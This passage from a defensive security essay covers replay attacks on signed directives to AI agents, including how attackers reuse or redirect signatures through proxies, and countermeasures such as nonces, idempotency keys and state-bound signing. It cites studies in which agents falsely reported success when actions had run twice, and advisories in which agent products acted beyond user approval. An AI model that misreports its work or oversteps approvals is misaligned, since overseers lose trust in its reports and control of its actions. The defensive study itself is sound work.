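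The replacement in step 3 does not break the administrator's signature. Adams and colleagues recommend storing the token in CMS as an *unsigned attribute*, a field that the signer's signature does not cover. The signature cannot cover the token because it must exist before the token, which contains a hash of it. In *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Header Parameter for Timestamp Tokens*, Birkholz, Fossati and Riechert (2026) add these tokens to a compact format for signed messages. They warn that an attacker could remove or replace a token that the signature does not cover, and advise protecting the whole message in transit and in storage. This does little to stop an attacker who already has write access to the storage, unless a further signature covers the directive and the token together.

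The authority in step 2 complies with the standard, which does not require the requester to be the signer. *Recommendation for Digital Signature Timeliness* (Barker, 2009) even describes a procedure in which the recipient of a signed message obtains the token. An organisation could run its own authority that issues tokens only to the signing service, and have its verifiers accept tokens only from that authority. This would prevent the attack as long as nobody could get the signing service to request a second token for an old signature.

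The more reliable solution is to put the time inside the signed bytes. The simplest way is for the signing service to write its own clock reading there. An attacker cannot update that reading without breaking the signature, but the verifier has to trust the service's clock. Barker's alternative is to obtain a token first and then sign the message and the token together. Since the token existed before the signature, *s* ≥ *t*, and:

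v − s ≤ v − t

The token now shows the directive's maximum age, much as a newspaper in a photograph shows the earliest day the picture could have been taken. It also prevents the attack Gong described, because a signing service with a fast clock cannot obtain a token from two hours in the future. If the service uses an old token by mistake, the directive merely expires early.

| Position of the time | What it shows about the signing | Can an attacker make an old directive look new? |
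|---|---|---|
| Signer's clock reading, inside the signed bytes | The time according to the signer | Only if the signer's clock was fast or the verifier's is slow |
| Token inside the signed bytes | It happened after the token's time | Only if the authority's clock was fast or the verifier's is slow |
| Token over the signature, outside the signed bytes | It happened before the token's time | Yes, by requesting a new token |
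| One token inside and another outside | It happened between the two times | Not if the verifier measures age from the inner token |

The US standards institute NIST (2025) has withdrawn Barker's document. When it proposed the withdrawal, NIST said other standards bodies had published more relevant and comprehensive guidance. The withdrawal does not affect the two inequalities, which depend only on the order of events.

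### Why code signing is a poor guide to expiry

Time-stamping authorities attach tokens to finished signatures to keep signed documents valid for longer, rather than to show that an instruction is fresh. A software publisher's certificate may expire a few years after the publisher signs a program, but customers still want to install it. According to the IETF's *Syntax for Binding Documents with Time-Stamps*, laws in several countries provide for time-stamping services mainly to extend the validity of signed documents.

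In the procedure Adams and colleagues describe, the verifier reads the time in the token and checks that it falls within the certificate's validity period. If the certificate authority has revoked the certificate, the verifier also checks that the revocation came after that time. If both checks succeed, the signature counts as valid, whatever today's date is. The procedure tests whether the certificate was good at the time of signing, and for that it is enough to know that the signature existed before the token's time.

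The code-signing procedure for timestamps can extend the period in which an attacker can replay a directive. Suppose an engineer signs a directive in March 2026 with a certificate that expires that December. If the bundle has no timestamp, a verifier that checks the certificate against today's date will reject the directive from January 2027. If the bundle has a timestamp token from March 2026, a verifier that follows the code-signing procedure will still accept the directive in 2028.

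The keys, certificates and signing services used for code signing can be reused directly for directives, as Keyfactor says. Keyfactor also calls code signing's verification workflows "directly reusable", but a workflow that treats timestamps as a reason to accept old signatures needs a further rule to reject them. It must apply that rule to a time inside the signed bytes.

Birkholz and colleagues describe how an attacker who tampers with the recipient's clock can make genuine signatures fail the check. That is the main danger for a document meant to remain valid, but for a directive meant to expire, the greater danger is that it passes the check after its expiry time.

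Short-lived certificates, which are used in document signing, can also make directives expire. Birkholz and colleagues mention such certificates as a reason to add a token, so that a signature can outlast its certificate. An organisation could instead issue signing certificates that last ten minutes and leave the token out. Every directive would then expire with its certificate, as long as verifiers checked the certificate against the current time and did not accept a token in place of that check. An attacker could still replay a directive until the certificate expired.

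Auditors may still need a timestamp token outside the signed bytes. Years later, an investigator may have to show that an employee signed an order before the employee's certificate was revoked, and the outer token is good evidence of that. An organisation can include both the token and a time inside the signed bytes if its software uses them separately. The archive uses the token to show that the signature was once valid, while the verifier measures the instruction's age only from the time inside the signed bytes.

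## Single-use records and legitimate retries

A signed timestamp shows how old a directive is, but a copy has the same timestamp as the original, so the contractor could submit the payment directive another 296 times within a 300-second window. To refuse those copies, the verifier has to store information about the directives it has accepted or is expecting.

### Three ways to recognise a repeat

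In the simplest method, the signing service puts a random nonce inside the signed bytes. The verifier keeps a *single-use record*, which is a list of the nonces it has accepted, and refuses any directive whose nonce is already on the list. The signer and the verifier don't need to be online at the same time, so an operator can sign a directive hours before an agent needs it.

A *challenge* is a random number that the verifier chooses:

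1. The signer tells the verifier that it has a directive to send.
2. The verifier generates a random number, stores it and sends it to the signer.
3. The signer puts the number in the directive, signs it and sends it.
4. The verifier checks the signature, finds the number among those it has issued, deletes it and accepts the directive.

A copy fails at step 4 because the verifier has already deleted the number. This method does not depend on clocks and fails safely. If the verifier loses its list of issued challenges, it refuses every directive that contains one and the signers have to start again, whereas a verifier that loses its list of used nonces accepts old directives again. However, signers cannot sign directives in advance if they use challenges.

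With a *counter*, the signer numbers its instructions and the verifier accepts only a number higher than the last one it accepted from that signer. The verifier stores just one number per signer, however many instructions arrive, but it rejects a legitimate payment 41 if payment 42 arrives first. Some blockchains are stricter and require each transaction from an account to have exactly the next number. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) warns that when an agent, its operator and an automated process all send from one account, they can choose the same number or leave a gap even without an attacker. It recommends allocating the numbers in one place, which a central signing service could do.

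| | Signer's nonce | Verifier's challenge | Rising counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | One | Three, including the signer's request | One |
| What the verifier stores | Every nonce accepted within the freshness window | Every challenge issued but not yet used | The highest number accepted from each signer |
| Connection needed | None between signer and verifier at signing | Signer and verifier online together | None between signer and verifier, but all servers signing for one signer share a counter |
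| If the verifier loses its record | Directives still within the window work again | Directives on their way fail | All old directives work again, unless they have expired |

Nonces and counters also need a time limit, because neither stops an attacker from holding back a directive and delivering it for the first time much later. With a counter, for example, a withheld directive 43 stays acceptable until the verifier accepts a higher number. For independent directives that people sign in advance, a nonce with a time limit is usually the best choice.

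### Checking and inserting in one step

When a directive arrives, a verifier with a nonce store should do the following:

1. Check the signature and the certificate chain.
2. Check that the signing time is within the permitted limits.
3. In a single indivisible operation, look for the signer's key and the nonce in the store and, if they are not there, insert them.
4. If the insertion succeeded, pass the directive to the agent. If the entry already existed, refuse the directive and log a possible replay.

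The verifier has to check the signature before it records the nonce as used. Otherwise an attacker who saw a directive in transit could send an unsigned message with the same nonce, and the verifier would then refuse the genuine directive as a repeat. In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026), an agent that receives a signed request from another agent marks the nonce as used only after checking the sender's identity, the time, the hashes and the signature.

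Step 3 has to be indivisible because a verifier usually handles several directives at once. Suppose the software looks up the nonce in one operation and inserts it in another, and the contractor submits two copies of the payment directive together:

| Time | Process A | Process B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Looks up the nonce and finds nothing | |
| 1 ms | | Looks up the nonce and finds nothing |
| 2 ms | Inserts the nonce and accepts the directive | |
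| 3 ms | | Inserts the nonce and accepts the directive |

Both copies lead to a payment, even though each process ran correctly. An attacker can make a double payment more likely by submitting hundreds of copies at once. A uniqueness rule in the database can prevent it by making the second insertion fail, and the verifier treats that failure as a replay.

Microsoft's *agentmesh 3.7.0*, a software library for messages between agents and their tools, uses a lock to keep other threads out while it reserves a nonce. While holding the lock, the function deletes expired entries, looks for the new nonce and inserts it. The library authenticates messages with a shared secret key instead of a public-key signature, but the nonce check works the same way. If a thread crashes while holding the lock, later calls return an error and the library rejects the message. This is the right behaviour, because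 if a verifier accepted directives whenever its store failed, attackers would have a reason to make the store fail.

### How long to keep a nonce

A store that never deletes entries grows without limit, as GnuTLS's *Anti-replay protection* notes about its own record of repeated connection requests. The time check lets the verifier delete old entries, and the check's time limits determine how soon it can do so.

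The verifier can accept a directive signed at *s* no earlier than *s* − *E* and no later than *s* + *W*, where *W* is again the freshness window and *E* the permitted postdating. If it accepts the original at the earliest moment, a copy stays acceptable for the whole of the interval between them. The retention time *R*, counted from acceptance, must therefore satisfy:

R ≥ (s + W) − (s − E) = W + E

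With Ratify's default limits of 300 and 60 seconds, the verifier has to keep each nonce for at least 360 seconds. It could instead delete each nonce when its clock passes *s* + *W*, which gives the same protection and removes most entries sooner. If a directive has its own expiry time, the verifier must keep the nonce until then.

The specification of INK, a messaging protocol for agents, satisfies the rule comfortably. INK's *Replay Protection* allows messages to be up to five minutes old or 30 seconds in the future, so *W* + *E* is 330 seconds, and requires receivers to remember nonces for ten minutes. A good reason to keep nonces for more than five minutes is that messages can be postdated. If receivers kept them for only five minutes, they could accept a message dated 30 seconds ahead, delete its nonce five minutes later, and accept a copy during the 30 seconds before the message expired.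 The specification gives a weaker reason, which is that an attacker could resend a message with a fresh timestamp after the receiver has deleted its nonce. That cannot happen if the signature covers the timestamp.

A retention time exactly equal to *W* + *E* can still leave a gap. Microsoft's library lets developers set the time tolerance and the retention time separately, without checking one against the other. Its tests use a tolerance of 60 seconds and a retention time of 120 seconds. The tolerance applies in both directions, so *W* + *E* is also 120 seconds. If a message arrives dated 60 seconds ahead, the library deletes its nonce at the start of the 120th second, but the time check still passes during that second, so a replay then succeeds. Making the retention time a few seconds longer closes the gap, and also covers a process that pauses between checking the time and inserting the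 nonce.

### How large the store becomes

If a verifier accepts λ directives per second and keeps each nonce for *R* seconds, the average number of entries is:

N = λR

At 50 directives per second and a retention time *R* of 360 seconds, the store holds 18,000 entries, or 1.8 megabytes if each entry takes 100 bytes. For overnight batch work with a nine-hour window and the same postdating limit, *R* is 32,460 seconds and it holds 1,623,000 entries, or about 162 megabytes. With no time limit, the store would grow by almost 1.6 billion entries a year. An attacker without a signing key cannot fill the store, because forged directives fail the signature check and copies add no new entries.

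A random nonce of 128 bits, the length INK requires, makes an accidental match practically impossible. Kerberos instead recognised repeats by the client's name and the time to the microsecond. K5Wiki's *replay cache collision avoidance* quotes the standard's warning that if a client's clock is too coarse, several legitimate requests can have the same time, and the server rejects all but the first as replays. MIT's developers completed a project to avoid such collisions in release 1.7 of their Kerberos software.

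### A published design

Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, specifies a protocol in which a trusted service signs the messages that AI agents send one another, and receivers check them offline. By default, a receiver keeps up to 4,096 nonces for each sender and applies these rules:

1. It refuses a message dated more than 300 seconds before or after the time on its own clock.
2. It refuses a message dated before the receiver created its record.
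3. It refuses a message dated at or before the sender's *floor*, explained below.
4. It refuses a message whose nonce is on the sender's list.
5. If a message passes, it adds the nonce and the date to the list and deletes expired entries. If more than 4,096 remain, it deletes the earliest arrivals and raises the floor to the latest date among them.

The floor lets the receiver limit its memory without accepting a repeat, but it also causes the receiver to refuse some genuine messages. The list covers the full 300 seconds only if a sender stays below about 13.7 messages a second. At 50 a second, it covers roughly the last 82 seconds, and the receiver refuses messages that took longer than that to arrive.

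Ghosh identifies a sender by the signing service's key together with the agent's name, because two services may each have an agent with the same name, and messages from one could otherwise raise the other's floor. A receiver also leaves the list unchanged if a message is addressed to someone else or if the receiver lacks the definition needed to read the request. The sender can submit the same message again once the receiver has that definition.

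Ghosh proves that a receiver following these rules accepts each message at most once, even if it restarts with an empty list. The proof assumes that no message arrives with a date later than the receiver's clock, although rule 1 allows such messages. Suppose the signing service's clock is 60 seconds fast. At 10:00:01 the receiver accepts a message dated 10:01:00, and at 10:00:20 it restarts with an empty list. An attacker who replays the message at 10:00:30 gets past rule 2, because the message's date is later than the restart. To prevent this, the receiver should refuse messages dated up to *E* after its restart, because no message it accepted before restarting can have a later date.

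### How a single-use record fails

If six verifiers each keep their own record, an attacker can use the same directive once at each of them. TLS 1.3 has the same problem with 0-RTT early data. According to Halfrost's *TLS 1.3 0-RTT and Anti-Replay*, which reproduces the TLS guidance, separate stores limit an attacker to one replay per zone (a group of servers that share a store). A safer design keeps the authoritative record in a single zone and has the others reject early data.

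Sharing one store among all verifiers solves the problem but adds a network request to every check. Another solution is to send every copy of an instruction to the same verifier. In Ghosh's software, each process keeps its own list, so an organisation running several instances of a receiver has to send all messages from one sender to the same instance. This works until that instance fails. If its traffic moves to an instance that has been running for weeks, the second instance's list lacks the sender's recent nonces, and its start date is too old to exclude the messages. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* describes agents that also keep nonces in the memory of a single process. The store supplied with Microsoft's library does the same, but developers can replace it with a shared one.

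A record held only in memory disappears when the verifier restarts. The original Kerberos standard, reproduced in Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia, requires a server that has lost its record to reject all requests until the permitted clock difference has passed. A verifier that accepts postdated directives would have to wait for *W* + *E*, or 360 seconds with Ratify's limits. Refusing only directives dated before the restart or up to *E* after it shortens the interruption for newly signed work to about a minute. Neither rule suits an overnight queue, because its directives all predate the restart and would have to be signed again. A system with such a queue must write its record to disk before the agent starts.

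Restoring a backup can be worse than starting with an empty record. Suppose the verifier accepts the payment directive at 10:01, the store fails at 10:02, and an administrator restores the 10:00 backup at 10:03. The restored record has no entry for the directive, but its start date is weeks old, so the rule about restarts does not exclude the copy. The administrator has to change the start date to the time of the restoration. Returning a virtual machine to an earlier snapshot has the same effect, and the person doing it may not think of the nonce store. If the verifier uses a counter, returning it from 45 to 41 makes directives 42 to 45 acceptable again while they still pass the other checks.

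**Records based on encoded text.** A verifier may try to avoid nonces by storing the signature, or a hash of the whole file, for each directive it accepts. This works only if an attacker cannot write the same directive in another way. An Ed25519 signature is 64 bytes long, and software often stores it as base64 text. The last character before the padding has four unused bits, so the same signature has 16 possible spellings. If the decoder ignores those bits, an attacker can replay the directive 15 times by changing only that character. Adding spaces to a file also changes its hash, and the signature remains valid if the verifier removes the spaces before checking it. Ghosh's protocol requires each value to have exactly one valid spelling, and specifies the details of Ed25519 verification because libraries differ on them.

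A nonce inside the signed bytes avoids most of these problems, provided the bytes also show where the nonce ends. Suppose a signer joins the time, the nonce and the text with colons and signs the result:

1772784000:k7:Urgent: transfer 1728 dollars to account 25519

An attacker could resubmit the same bytes with "k7:Urgent" as the nonce and the rest as the text. The signature would still be valid, the nonce would be new, and the agent would pay again. Giving the nonce a fixed length, or forbidding colons in it, prevents this.

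### When the repeat is legitimate

A verifier that relies on a single-use record cannot distinguish a genuine retry from an attack. Suppose the finance employee's software submits the payment directive and the connection fails before a reply arrives. The software submits it again, and the verifier refuses it as a replay. The refusal shows that the verifier accepted an earlier copy, but not that the agent made the payment. If the employee then signs a new directive, the verifier will accept its new nonce, and the company may pay twice.

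The verifier also has to cope with crashes. It can record the nonce before the agent acts or afterwards, and a crash between the two steps has different consequences:

| Order | State after the crash | What happens to a retry |
|---|---|---|
| Record, then execute | The nonce is on the list but the agent has not paid | The verifier refuses it, and the payment is lost |
| Execute, then record | The agent has paid but the nonce is not on the list | The verifier accepts it, and the agent pays twice |

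Engineers call it *at-most-once* execution when the verifier records the nonce before the agent acts, and *at-least-once* execution when it records the nonce afterward. Executing first also gives an attacker more time, because the agent may work for several minutes before the nonce is recorded, and any copy that arrives during that time will be accepted. For payments and other one-time operations, the verifier should therefore record the nonce first and handle lost tasks separately.

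If the instruction changes only the database that also holds the nonces, the software can record the nonce and make the change in one transaction, so that a crash leaves either both or neither. A database transaction cannot cover a bank transfer or a certificate request, because these take effect in another organisation's system. In those cases, the verifier can at least store a status with the nonce, writing "started" before the agent acts and "done" with the result afterwards. An entry marked "started" with no result means that the outcome is uncertain.

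### Idempotency keys and stored results

An *idempotency key* is an identifier that a client sends with a request so that the receiving service can recognise a retry. The service performs the action at most once for each key and answers a repeated request with the result of the first attempt. With a nonce, the verifier refuses the repeat instead. One identifier inside a signed directive can serve as both nonce and idempotency key if the verifier stores the result with it.

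Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, use this method when an organisation withdraws an agent's authority. Once no remaining task can use that authority, their protocol issues a signed certificate confirming this. Each request for the certificate has an identifier and a hash of its contents, and the service handles repeats as follows:

- If the identifier and the hash both match an earlier request, it returns the identical stored certificate.
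- If the identifier matches but the hash differs, it refuses the request.
- If the identifier is new but the certificate for that withdrawal already exists, it also refuses.

The last rule would protect a company whose employee signs a second directive after a lost reply. To apply it, a payment system would have to identify each debt, for example by its invoice number, and refuse to pay the same invoice under a new nonce. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* similarly gives each request one nonce and the authorisation inside it another. If an agent puts a used authorisation in a newly signed request, the receiver refuses the request because the authorisation's nonce has already been used. The receiver marks that nonce as used only after checking the rest of the request, so a faulty request does not use up the authorisation.

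Zhu and Wang's software takes an exclusive lock before each change, reloads the stored state while holding the lock, and writes the new state to disk so that it survives a crash. A process that started before a recent change therefore cannot act on an outdated copy in its memory.

Returning stored results creates a small risk, because an attacker who replays a directive may receive the result. If the directive makes a payment, that result might be only a confirmation number, but if it creates an account, the result might be a password. The verifier should send stored results only to a sender it has authenticated separately.

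The choice of key matters as much as the storage. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes tools that compute the key from selected parts of a request and, by default, return the stored result to any request with the same key for 24 hours. Suppose the selected parts are the amount and the account, and a company owes a supplier 1728 dollars for each of two deliveries on the same day. When the agent requests the second payment, the tool returns the confirmation of the first and doesn't send the money. A replay after 24 hours triggers a new payment unless another check stops it.

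*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) adds a time period to the key calculation. With one-hour periods, a request at 10:59:58 and its retry at 11:00:03 have different keys, so the service performs both. Two genuine payments within the same hour still share a key. A random identifier that the signer puts in the instruction avoids both errors because it changes only when the signer issues a new instruction.

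### Why checking first is not enough

An agent that is unsure whether its first attempt succeeded could check the account before trying again. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how well this works. Nine recent language models carried out tasks such as billing customers and sending announcements in simulated services that sometimes timed out or failed in other ways. Li also varied the software around the models, for a total of 25,930 runs.

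When the service had completed the action and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5 percent of runs, because they checked before retrying. When the request took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, the same models produced a duplicate in 56 percent of runs, because they checked, found nothing and retried before the first request took effect. When the network delivered a single request twice, duplicates occurred in 74 percent of runs. The agents could not prevent this by checking, because they received no error.

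Li also proves that no amount of checking can solve the problem of late requests unless the agent knows the longest possible delay. Suppose the service never performs the first request in one case, and performs it after the agent has stopped waiting in another. The agent observes the same things in both cases until the service performs the late request. To be sure of completing the task in the first case, the agent must eventually send the request again, which creates a duplicate in the second case.

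Waiting works if the delay has a known limit. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, the instruction was executed exactly once in 99 percent of runs when the software waited 120 seconds before checking. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour achieved this in only 84 percent of runs, and the average run took almost 50 minutes. Idempotency keys that the software attached automatically achieved it in 94 percent of runs, in a minute and a half.

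Across the experiment's faults, offering a key for every action reduced duplicates from 28 to 4 percent without any change to the models. The remaining duplicates came from agents that misused the keys. In the tests with late requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key produced a duplicate. Duplicates resulted from 68 percent of the 56 retries whose first attempt had no key, and from both retries for which the agent invented a new key. *RetryBench* (2026), another test of how models recover from failures, states the rule behind these results in its instructions: requests with different keys do not cancel each other out, and a key cannot protect an earlier request that omitted it.

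The software should therefore take the key from the signed directive and attach it to the first attempt, rather than rely on the model to include it. It should also avoid hidden retries. When Li added a layer that automatically repeated failed requests, as many software libraries do, the share of runs with exactly one execution fell from 72 to 50 percent. An agent's report is a poor way to find duplicates, because the agents reported success in 90 percent of the runs that contained a duplicate execution.

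### A container that verifies at launch

In Keyfactor's container design, every restart gives the agent the same directive again. Kubernetes allows six retries by default, so a container that always crashes just after paying would run seven times and pay $12,096 instead of $1,728.

The optional timestamp check only partly helps. If a container restarts within seconds, the directive is still inside a 300-second window, so the check still accepts it. If the container crashes before paying and takes six minutes to restart, the check rejects a directive that no agent has carried out.

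A nonce list inside the container does not help either, because it disappears with the container. MIT Kerberos, for example, stores its *replay cache* as a file in a temporary directory by default. The container also cannot use Ghosh's rule about restarts. The organisation signs a directive before the container starts, so a container that rejected all directives signed before it started would reject every task.

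The record has to be outside the container, and the container has to consult it before starting the agent:

1. The container checks the signature and the time, then sends the directive's identifier to the external store.
2. If the identifier is new, the store inserts it with the status "started", in one indivisible step, and the container passes the directive to the agent.
3. If the status is "done", the container reports success and exits without starting the agent.
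4. If the status is "started", the container does not begin the task again. It starts a recovery procedure or alerts a person.

In step 3, the container reports success when it detects a repeat because Kubernetes would count an error as another failure and start the container again. Kubernetes could eventually mark the job as failed even though the payment had gone through. The store should let containers add entries and mark them as done but not delete them, so that an attacker who controls one container cannot make its old directives usable again.

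A status of "started" may mean that the first container has crashed, or that it is still working and has only lost its connection. Stopping it may not prevent its actions from taking effect, because it may already have sent the requests. In one of Zhu and Wang's tests, a worker process acknowledged that its task had been cancelled, but an action it had already scheduled still took effect. The action failed only when the receiving service was itself configured to refuse anything based on the old authority. If both containers take their idempotency keys from the directive, a payment service that honours those keys makes only one payment, whichever request arrives first.

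### Tasks left half done

Many directives involve several actions, and a crash can interrupt them partway. Suppose an agent has a directive to pay five invoices, and its container crashes after the third payment. If the organisation keeps only one record for the whole directive, it can either refuse to run the directive again, leaving two suppliers unpaid, or run it again and pay three suppliers twice.

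Giving each action its own key avoids this choice. The software can combine the directive's identifier with the invoice number, so a second run uses the same five keys. The payment service then returns the stored results for three invoices and pays the other two. In Li's tests, when a service stopped halfway through a group of database entries, agents without keys created duplicates in 25 percent of runs, while agents with keys that let the service continue where it had stopped created none.

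This works only if the second run divides the work the same way as the first. Invoice numbers do not change, but a language model asked to "prepare the office for the new employee" may choose different steps each time, and a key for a step in the first plan would then not match any step in the second. The agent could save its plan before acting, so that a new container continues with that plan instead of making another.

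Some half-finished tasks cannot simply continue. The agent enrolling a certificate for billing-agent might crash after the authority has issued it. If the agent had already saved the private key, a recovery program can download the certificate and install it. If not, the certificate is useless, and an administrator should revoke it and sign a new directive with a new identifier.

Asking a person is also the safest response when the software cannot establish what happened. Some services in Li's tests offered no way to look up past actions. With those services, the strongest models referred the problem to a simulated operator in 87 percent of the runs in which an apparently failed request had taken effect or later would. They created duplicates in 13 percent of those runs, compared with 28 to 31 percent for actions they could look up but that had no key. The simulated operator always knew the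 truth and usually answered within 15 minutes, whereas a real operator might have to call the bank to find out.

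## Binding an instruction to its recipient, task and circumstances

A record of used nonces stops a verifier from accepting the same instruction twice, but not from accepting one meant for another system. Suppose the test system has carried out the engineer's instruction to delete all customer records, and an attacker submits a copy to the live database. The verifier there keeps its own record, which doesn't contain the nonce, so it accepts the copy.

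A record shared by both verifiers would stop this copy, but only because the test system acted first. If the attacker intercepts the original and sends it to the live database, the shared record does not yet contain the directive, so the live database accepts it and loses its customer records. When the engineer resends the directive to the test system, its verifier refuses it as a replay. Preventing this requires the signed bytes to identify the system the engineer meant.

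### Signed fields for recipient, agent, task and scope

The signing service could add four fields to the directive before signing it:

| Field | Example | What the software compares it with | Effect on a replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | test-db-01 | The verifier's own identity | The live database's verifier refuses the copy |
| Agent | db-maintenance | The agent the verifier is about to start | Another agent on the same machine, perhaps with wider permissions, cannot act on it |
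| Task | Change request 2291 | The task now open | The copy fails once the change request is closed |
| Scope | Delete and insert, customer tables only | Each action the agent attempts | The copy may still run, but can do less damage |

The recipient field works only if the verifier gets its own name from a source that attackers can't change. Someone who controls a container's launch settings could start it beside the live database and call it "test-db-01". Organisations also reuse host names, so an identifier that they never reassign is safer. If a coordinator and several specialists all need to verify an instruction, the signer can list them all as readers and name the one that should act.

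Agent products have had failures of this kind without any attacker replaying a signature. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security advisories for flaws, all since fixed, in the agent products OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. In each case, the software did something that a user's approval or an operator's policy did not cover. In two OpenClaw cases, an approval for one machine led to a file transfer or a command on another. In a third, OpenClaw ran an approved command in the wrong directory.

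One signature should cover all the fields together. Santos-Grueiro shows what can go wrong when software checks each condition separately. Suppose a manager gives approval 3 for a support ticket at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8, and the manager gives approval 4 for that version but later revokes it. If the software checks separately for an approval that is still in force and an approval for the current version, approval 3 passes the first check and approval 4 passes the second. The software then makes the change, even though no approval in force covers the ticket at version 8.

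### Web Bot Auth and the second server

Web Bot Auth is a proposal at the IETF, the internet standards body, for signing web requests from AI agents and other automated programs. A website can then recognise an agent without relying on its network address. Meunier and Major (2026), who work at Cloudflare and Google, set out the August 2026 draft in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*.

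The draft requires the agent to sign either the site's host name or the full address of the page. The signed data must also include the creation time, an expiry time, an identifier for the key and a fixed label. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of at most 24 hours.

If an agent signs only the host name, its signature doesn't cover the path, the body or the method (which determines whether the request reads a page or submits data). Anyone who sees the agent's request for a shop's price list can attach its signature to an order for the same shop, and the signature remains valid until it expires. This is worse than replay because the attacker can change the request. Meunier and Major recommend signing the method and path as well. They leave a hash of the body optional because most automated traffic only reads pages, and because agents would have to hold data in memory to compute the hash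 instead of sending the data as they produce it.

The nonce is also only recommended, although the draft's security section describes it as mandatory. Websites may require a nonce to be unique everywhere or only within one location or period, or they may not check it at all.

Even a strict nonce check can fail when a site uses two cloud providers. Each provider runs a *reverse proxy*, a server that receives requests on the site's behalf. Hoyland and Patton, in *Replay attacks on HTTP Signatures*, describe the following attack in slides for an IETF meeting:

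1. The agent signs a request for the site, with a new nonce, and sends it to provider A.
2. Provider A decrypts the request, as it must to do its job, and keeps a copy.
3. Provider A opens its own connection to provider B and sends the copy.
4. Provider B finds the right host name, a valid signature and a nonce it has never seen, and accepts the request.

The providers don't share their records of used nonces, and even if they did, a dishonest provider A could leave a nonce out. Hoyland and Patton give the example of a site that charges agents two cents per request, where provider A could run up an agent's bill by replaying its requests. They say a nonce doesn't help here, but it does limit the damage if provider B keeps a complete record. Provider A could then replay each request only once, doubling the bill, whereas without nonces it could replay it any number of times before expiry.

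A nonce works better against a *forward proxy*, which passes on the agent's requests, because the site has already recorded the nonce by the time the copy arrives. But if the proxy holds back the original request, the site has no record of the nonce, and the proxy can deliver the request almost a day later.

Meunier and Major tell proxies not to replay signatures, and suggest that a site check signatures itself. If both providers forward requests to one server that keeps a single record, it can recognise a second copy of a request. Meunier and Major also suggest that the site choose the nonce as a challenge. The challenge gives weaker protection if the providers do the checking, because provider A could get a challenge from provider B and present it to the agent as its own. Burrows and colleagues found that the draft of X.509 allowed the same trick.

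Hoyland and Patton propose binding the signature to the TLS connection instead. Both ends can use the connection's secrets to compute a 32-byte value that nobody else knows, called *exported keying material*. The agent includes this value in the data it signs. The connection between provider A and provider B has a different value, so provider B rejects the copy. EST protects certificate requests in a similar way with tls-unique.

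This binding also blocks legitimate requests that pass through a decrypting forward proxy, because the agent's connection to the proxy has a different value from the proxy's connection to the site. The agent would need another secure way to tell the site which value it used. Many web libraries also hide the details of the TLS connection from developers.

An operator who signs a directive in advance has no connection to bind it to, so the practical substitute is to name the recipient. A name does not prevent replay between recipients that share it. In the Web Bot Auth case, the host name was correct at both providers, and a directive addressed to "the database verifier" would likewise work once at every verifier with that name. Each verifier needs its own name, or verifiers that share a name must also share a nonce record.

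### Conditions on the state of the system

A recipient field would not have prevented Friday's replay of Tuesday's directive to open port 5432, because the attacker sent the directive to the firewall it was meant for. The signer could instead make the directive conditional on the firewall's state. Only a well-chosen condition protects against replay, but it does so even if the verifier has lost its nonce record.

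Suppose the firewall numbers every change to its rules, and its rules are at revision 118 on Tuesday morning. Opening the port makes revision 119, and closing it makes revision 120. The table compares three conditions that the administrator could have signed:

| Condition | Tuesday 08:05, before the repair | Tuesday 09:00, port open | Friday 02:00, port closed again |
|---|---|---|---|
| The port is closed | Met | Not met | Met |
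| The rules have a particular hash | Met | Not met | Met, if no other rule has changed |
| The rules are at revision 118 | Met | Not met | Not met |

The first two conditions describe the state, and closing the port restored it. Programmers call this the *ABA problem*: a value changes from A to B and back to A, so a check for A misses both changes. The instruction "Add two servers if four are running" has the same problem, because it becomes executable again whenever the number returns to four. A revision number only rises, so checking it shows whether anything changed in between.

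The revision number must rise even when an administrator changes a rule by hand, and the firewall has to check the number and make the change in one indivisible step. Restoring the firewall from a backup can bring back revision 118 and make the old directive valid again. Santos-Grueiro's design therefore combines the version number with a single-use nonce, which blocks a second use even if the version number goes back.

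A network can use one number, called a *configuration epoch*, for all its devices. Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, tested such an epoch on live routing networks. The epoch protects agents' evidence about the network, not instructions, but the test shows what checking only the content can miss. After collecting evidence that a network worked, the researchers introduced a fault and resubmitted the old evidence. A checker that examined only the content accepted it in all nine cases, while a broker that compared epochs rejected it each time.

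Zhang and colleagues also gave two language models 24 altered sets of evidence, some containing outdated snapshots. Both models accepted all 24, while a simple program rejected them all. The researchers had written the program to detect these kinds of defect, so it might not catch others. Comparing two epoch numbers is a similarly narrow task, so ordinary code should do it.

A network-wide epoch also invalidates instructions that are still appropriate. If an operator signs a directive at 17:00 for a job at 02:00, any router change that evening blocks it. Separate counters for each device avoid this, but an instruction then stays valid even if a change on another device makes it dangerous. Zhang and colleagues' system also doesn't detect changes that bypass its broker, so closing a port by hand would not change the epoch.

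A *drift check* is more tolerant. In *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026), just before acting on an approval, a broker compares the system's live state with the evidence behind that approval, and refuses if the difference exceeds a set margin. It also compares the policy version and a revocation epoch, a number that rises when the organisation cancels outstanding approvals. In one example, an agent gets approval to open port 443 during an outage. If someone changes the firewall's rules before the broker acts, the broker aborts.

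A reversed change can defeat this check. Once somebody removes the rule for port 443, the live state matches the original evidence again. An attacker who copied the signed approval could then reuse it until it expired, unless the policy or the revocation epoch had changed. He and Yu's approval has no nonce, and the checks they list for the broker don't include a search for earlier use. The system logs every execution, so the broker could check the log. Verification took a median of 0.15 milliseconds in a prototype on one workstation with simulated targets, which suggests that another lookup would be practical.

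### Authenticated prompts and context

Rajagopalan and Rao combine several of these bindings for agents that work through a task in many steps. They sign each prompt's text, identifier, parent (the prompt from which the agent derived it), policy and metadata. A derived prompt also includes the text and signature of its parent and of the user's original request. The agent can use a resource only if the parent prompt, the tool and the organisation all allow it, so later prompts can narrow the user's permissions but not widen them.

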